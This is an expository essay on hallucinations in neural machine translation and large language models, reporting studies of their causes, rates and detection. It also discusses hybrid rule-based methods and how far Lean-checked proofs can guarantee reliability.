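*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example from a neural network that translated German into English. The German sentence, *Tickets für Busse und die U-Bahn ist zu teuer, vor allem in Stockholm*, means that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The network translated this as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."

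A rule-based translator would fail differently. The German sentence wrongly pairs a plural subject with a singular verb, so a strict parser might reject it and leave the program to translate word by word. If the dictionary also lacked *U-Bahn* and the idiom *vor allem* ("especially"), the output might be "Tickets for buses and the U-Bahn is too dear, before all in Stockholm." This translation has an untranslated word, a wrong sense and bad grammar, but readers can see that something went wrong and still learn that the tickets cost too much.

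A linguist can also find the cause and add an entry for *vor allem*. But the new entry matches *vor allem Volk*, "in front of all the people", and the program may now translate that as "especially people". The linguist then has to add another rule and rerun the program on old texts to look for similar errors. A network has no entry to correct. Its developers can retrain it on better data or check its output afterwards, but retraining may change translations that were right.

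### Provoking hallucinations with one extra word

Researchers call the sentence about the hotel a hallucination, meaning fluent output that the input or the facts do not support. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two main types. Detached hallucinations are fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one network turned a German sentence about thorough inspections into a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Oscillatory hallucinations repeat the same words or phrases, and researchers count them as hallucinations even when they are not fluent.

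Raunak and colleagues suspected that networks hallucinate most easily on sentences they have memorised. They tested this as follows:

1. They trained ten small networks, each on a different random selection from 160,000 German–English sentence pairs.
2. For each pair, they compared translations by networks that had trained on it with translations by networks that had not. A large difference in quality meant that the networks had memorised the pair.
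3. They took the 100 most strongly memorised sentences and 100 others at random, and tried adding each of 30 common words to the start of every sentence.
4. They counted a hallucination when a reasonable translation changed into one that shared almost nothing with it.

At least one added word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the others. The difference shrank to eight sentences against four when the researchers measured memorisation by counting only exact matches with the reference translation.

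For the memorised sentences, this looks like very crude pattern matching. The network had linked a translation to one particular string, and an extra word broke the link. But 99 of the 100 other sentences passed the same test, so the network did not translate most sentences this way.

Faulty training data can also cause hallucinations. The team added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training set, in which many different German sentences shared the same few English translations. The network then translated a remark about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". A network trained without the mismatched pairs translated it correctly.

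### Counting them in ordinary text

In their 2022 study, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins looked for hallucinations that had not been deliberately provoked. They trained a network on two-thirds of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. They used several automatic methods to select 3,415 suspicious translations, which professional translators then classified.

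The translators judged 2,048 of these correct and found ordinary errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 had no connection with the source, 90 had some connection and 86 were repetitive. Hallucinations made up 9 per cent of the sample, but the sample contained only suspicious translations, so the rate in ordinary text would be far lower.

The best warning sign available without a reference translation was the network's own confidence, which the researchers calculated as the average log probability of the tokens in its output:

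confidence = (1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source sentence, y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the translation, and L is the number of tokens. If a network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a translation, its confidence is about −0.14. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, its confidence is about −1.24. The two translations may read equally well, and translation services don't normally show users these numbers.

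The researchers also tried to repair 200 translations that this measure had flagged. They had the network translate each sentence ten more times, with random parts of the network switched off, and used a scoring program to choose the best version. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. In most cases, then, the network was able to translate the sentence, and had hallucinated partly by chance.

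The amount of training data greatly affects how often translation systems hallucinate. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested M2M, a family of networks that translate between 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a smaller network trained to imitate the largest of them. The table gives average hallucination rates for translation into and out of English.

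| Network | Languages with little data | Moderate data | Plentiful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A few languages account for much of the first column. The large network's median rate for languages with little data was 2.2 per cent, far below the average. SMaLL100 did better on these languages although it was the smallest network. Its developers gave every language pair equal weight in training and used a smaller decoder, which probably made it depend more on the source sentence. Its translations were not always better, however, because a translation can stay close to the source and still be wrong.

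### Rates for large language models

Language models also fail in other ways. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, it sometimes answered in the wrong language, added material or said it could not translate the sentence. Later studies therefore often use a wider definition. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), for example, counts any failure to follow the instruction to translate, including a refusal. Rates from these studies are not directly comparable with earlier rates.

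Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, had four language models translate about 4 million English texts into 11 widely used languages. Three language models screened the 16 million translations, and professional linguists checked the suspicious ones and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations. That is about one in 3,000 translations, though the screening may have missed others. The rate was highest, at about 0.24 per cent, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose with length after that.

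The team then used the source texts behind these failures to test 17 models. Hallucination rates ranged from 33 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 84 per cent for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance. Because these texts had already caused a hallucination, the rates are a poor guide to normal use. Leading models had hallucination rates close to zero on tests that predate language models, so those tests are no longer very informative.

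A test on a small sample could easily miss failures this rare. If a system hallucinates once in 3,000 texts, about 72 per cent of 1,000-text tests will contain no hallucinations (0.99967¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72).

Translation remains much worse for languages with little data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that hallucinations were common when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, into English. In many cases the models' translations of medical conversations were entirely hallucinated, often with religious themes.

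Much higher figures sometimes come from tasks other than translation. Thoresen and Smart (2026) report in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that up to 60 per cent of a very small model's answers contained a hallucination, with the worst results in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better. The benchmark tested question answering, where a model has to compose an answer, whereas in translation the source text supplies all the content.

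*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 2,178 English sentences that caused hallucinations when a model translated them into Chinese. Very few of them did so when it translated them into other languages. If the model had failed to represent the meaning of the English sentences, we would expect trouble in every language, so the fault seems to lie more in producing the Chinese than in reading the English. This fits the evidence that language models share much of their processing of a source text across target languages.

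### Why fluent errors are hard to notice

People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they have to judge the output by how it reads. Clumsy wording is a useful warning in rule-based output, where it often coincides with mistakes. It is less useful in neural output, because a network's English reads just as well when it mixes up tickets and hotels.

Context may help a reader spot the sentence about the hotel in an article about fares, but it helps little with small additions. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, describe a Dutch translation in which "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became North Korea's programme, although the English sentence doesn't name a country. In a similar case from Wu and colleagues, "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" became a Chinese sentence saying that the speaker had bought it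 on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

Both additions are plausible, and the first may be true. A model could have added *North Korea* because the words often appear near "nuclear" and "missile", or because it represented the likely subject of the sentence. Bar-Hillel wanted translators to know about the world, but here that knowledge would have helped cause the error. A faithful translator also has to keep what the text says separate from what is probably true.

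Checking programs shouldn't flag every added word, because some additions help the reader, such as the full form of an abbreviation. Vasileva and Sim tried pairing the words of the source with those of the translation and flagging any run of two or three unpaired words. This method misses one-word additions. It can also miss an addition that the program pairs with a word in the source, such as *Noord-Korea* with *its*.

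Other automatic checks don't solve the problem either. In a 2025 competition to mark the exact location of errors, the best programs scored between 9 and 13 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for human annotators, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). Programs may still detect some errors that people miss, since *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) found that language models were often more sensitive than people to subtle errors.

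Wrong names are a particular weakness of translation metrics. Kim and colleagues changed the names in reference translations, for example replacing Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso, then scored the same machine translation against both versions. A good metric should give a higher score with the correct reference. The best of the newer metrics gave a higher score with the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, and an older metric that compares strings of letters did so in 98 per cent.

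### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

A system that can do a difficult task may still be too unreliable to depend on. METR, a research organisation, measures both difficulty and reliability. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. It then estimates the task lengths at which a model succeeds in 50 per cent and 80 per cent of attempts.

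For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the first figure at 16 hours or more and the second at about 3 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks.

Even an 80 per cent success rate is too low for many purposes. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. If the model's success rate is 50 per cent at exactly 16 hours and 80 per cent at exactly 3 hours, extending the curve puts 99 per cent at tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. METR doesn't publish that number, and a curve fitted to longer tasks may be wrong for short ones. If the true 50 per cent figure is above 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99 per cent figure would be even shorter.

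This explains why the same system can produce an impressive result and an elementary mistake. A model that completes a 16-hour task half the time will still fail some one-hour tasks, and a single success doesn't show whether it would succeed again. Success rates on these tasks don't measure how reliable the model is at translation, where nearly every attempt produces something usable.

### Proof on one side, error rates on the other

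An explicit model lets people prove some facts about a system's behavior before running it. If every rule in a chess program produces only legal moves, the program will never make an illegal one, and a programmer can prove this from the code without playing a game. Similarly, a linguist can show that a generator's output always follows its grammar.

People mostly have to judge a large network's reliability by testing it and counting its errors. If a translation system makes no serious errors in n randomly chosen texts, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of such errors is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. For 3,000 texts, that limit is about 0.1 per cent. The limit applies only to texts of the kind tested, so a test on news reports gives no such limit for medical conversations.

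Tiny networks are a partial exception, since Quirke and colleagues verified the whole algorithm a small transformer uses to add numbers. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model that translates.

But a proof about an explicit model shows only that the program follows the model, which may be wrong. If a Czech dictionary pairs *nurse* only with the feminine *sestra*, a rule-based system will always describe the two men who share a world record as women, even though its nouns and adjectives agree perfectly. It calculates no probability that could show the choice is uncertain. An explicit model can also be incomplete. Transformer describes a medical program from the 1970s whose developers turned doctors' accounts of how they recognised infections into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words.

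Combining the two approaches is attractive because a network can cover what people have not written down, while an explicit model can enforce the rules they have specified. How well the combination works depends on which part can override the other.

### A second translator and a list of required terms

The simplest way to combine systems is to replace a suspicious translation with one from another system. Guerreiro and colleagues tried this with M2M in 2023. Other M2M networks often repeated the same detached hallucinations, probably because they had learned from the same data. Switching to ChatGPT or to NLLB, a translation network from a different family, improved the results considerably. A second system helps if it tends to fail on different sentences, though it doesn't guarantee a good translation.

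Companies also often require fixed translations for technical terms. A door maker, for example, may want *lock* to become *Schloss* in German. One method, constrained decoding, guarantees that the required word appears. The decoder keeps several partial translations at once and accepts a finished one only if it contains *Schloss*.

Requiring a program to use the translations in a word list doesn't guarantee a good sentence. "The door has two locks" needs the plural *Schlösser*, but a program that has to use the exact form in the list may produce *zwei Schloss*. If a customer's letter mentions a canal lock, which is a *Schleuse* in German, the program will still use *Schloss*, the word for a door lock, so a person has to decide where each entry applies.

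A second method puts the required term into the source sentence, next to the word it translates, and trains the network on many such examples. The network can then learn to change the term's ending where German requires it. When Georgiana Dinu and colleagues at Amazon tested this in 2019, their network used the required terms more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with roughly three-quarters when the terms were not inserted. The sentences read more naturally than with strict enforcement, but the network could still leave out a required term.

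### Dictionaries and rules for languages with little data

For a language with little text, software can look up each source word in a dictionary and put the entries into a language model's prompt. In the Kalamang experiment, a word list alone helped a great deal. In 2023 Hongyuan Lu and colleagues reported an even larger gain when ChatGPT translated English into Serbian in Cyrillic letters, from about 3 to 43 out of 100. Such a low starting score suggests that ChatGPT had been writing Serbian in Latin letters. If so, the dictionary may mainly have shown it which alphabet to use.

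The dictionary supplies words that the model may never have learned, but the model still chooses which sense to use, adds the word endings and arranges the sentence. It can also ignore an entry or invent a word form.

Rules can also supply a complete draft. In 2007, researchers from SYSTRAN and the University of Edinburgh trained a statistical system to correct the output of SYSTRAN's rule-based translator, and the corrected translations scored much higher on automatic measures. A language model could do the same job today and would probably produce smoother text. But it could also delete a negation or add a country, so any guarantee that came with the draft no longer holds once the model rewrites it.

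Jared Coleman and colleagues reversed the order in 2024 for Owens Valley Paiute, an endangered language of California with almost no published text. A language model first breaks an English sentence into simple ones, for example with just a subject, a verb and an object. A program then uses hand-written rules to build the Paiute sentences. Because the rules come last, the output follows the grammar the linguists wrote.

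The unchecked step is now the simplification. "Sam would have swum if the lake had been warmer" might become "Sam swims" and "the lake is warm", and the program would translate both correctly without conveying that Sam stayed out of the water. Coleman's system reduces this risk by having the language model turn the result back into English so that the user can see what has changed, but the model can make mistakes in that step too.

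### Letting a language model write the explicit model

Marcus's example of an illegal chess move suggests another division of labour. Instead of choosing moves itself, a language model can write a program that represents the game. In 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with ten games, four of which they had invented. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The language model receives the rules in English and some recorded games.
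2. It writes code that stores the position, lists the legal moves and calculates what each move does.
3. A computer runs the code on the recorded games and reports any disagreement.
4. The language model corrects the code and tries again.
5. An ordinary search program uses the finished code to look ahead and choose moves.

The resulting player did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing its own moves directly, in nine of the ten games.

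People can read this model and correct it, although nobody wrote it by hand. The search uses the code to keep track of every piece, however long the game lasts. Running the code shows that it agrees with the recorded games, but not that it is right about situations that never arose in them. In chess, for example, a king may not castle out of check. If nobody tried this in the recorded games, code that allows it could pass every test. The networks that learned from championship games and shortest routes had the same weakness, but in code, a person who knows the rules can find the faulty line.

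The method also only works for rules that can be written as a program. For translation, a language model could write code that conjugates every regular verb in a language, and a linguist could check the code. It would be much harder to write a program that determines who can hold a men's record, what a conference paper is and how large a playpen is.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the strongest guarantee. In Lean, the language used in the Erdős tests, a proof consists of small steps that a short program called the kernel can check. A language model can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the kernel and Lean's basic assumptions, not on the language model.

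Without such a check, a research-level proof is hard to verify unless experts review it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) makes this point about ten research problems that the company's model attempted in February. The problems required long arguments in specialised fields. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten other open problems, this time with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no instance of "sorry", the word Lean programmers write in place of an unproved step.

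Accounts differ slightly on who wrote those files. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people helped to put the proofs into Lean, while an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* says that the model did it. This doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, because the kernel applies the same test whoever wrote them. It matters more who wrote and checked the statements that the proofs establish.

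Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose that someone wants to state the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They might write:

for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with p − q ≤ 2

This looks reasonable but doesn't say that p is the larger prime. If p is 11 and q is 101, then p − q is −90, which is no more than 2. The statement therefore follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a correct proof of it in a few lines, but the conjecture would remain open.

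Lean's conventions can cause subtler mistakes. For the natural numbers, it defines both 3 − 5 and division by zero as 0. This is convenient for programmers, but a statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may become easier to prove, or false, without anyone noticing. A careful reader can usually find such errors, since a statement is often far shorter than its proof, but may also have to check definitions elsewhere in the files that the statement depends on.

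OpenAI's release of October 2026 was much larger. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs but others did not, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check every argument in those results, whereas for the ones with Lean proofs they mainly have to check that the formal statements match the claims.

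A valid proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's August announcement left out the number of failed attempts. Terence Tao has complained about this kind of omission.

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Jeremy Avigad says that many companies see combining machine learning's insights with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence. Translation shows how hard it would be to extend this beyond mathematics. To check a translation as Lean checks a proof, a program would need the meaning of both sentences in a formal language, which would be an interlingua. A person or a network would first have to convert each sentence into it. If the converter read *nurses* as women both times, the two formal versions would match and the program would accept the mistake.
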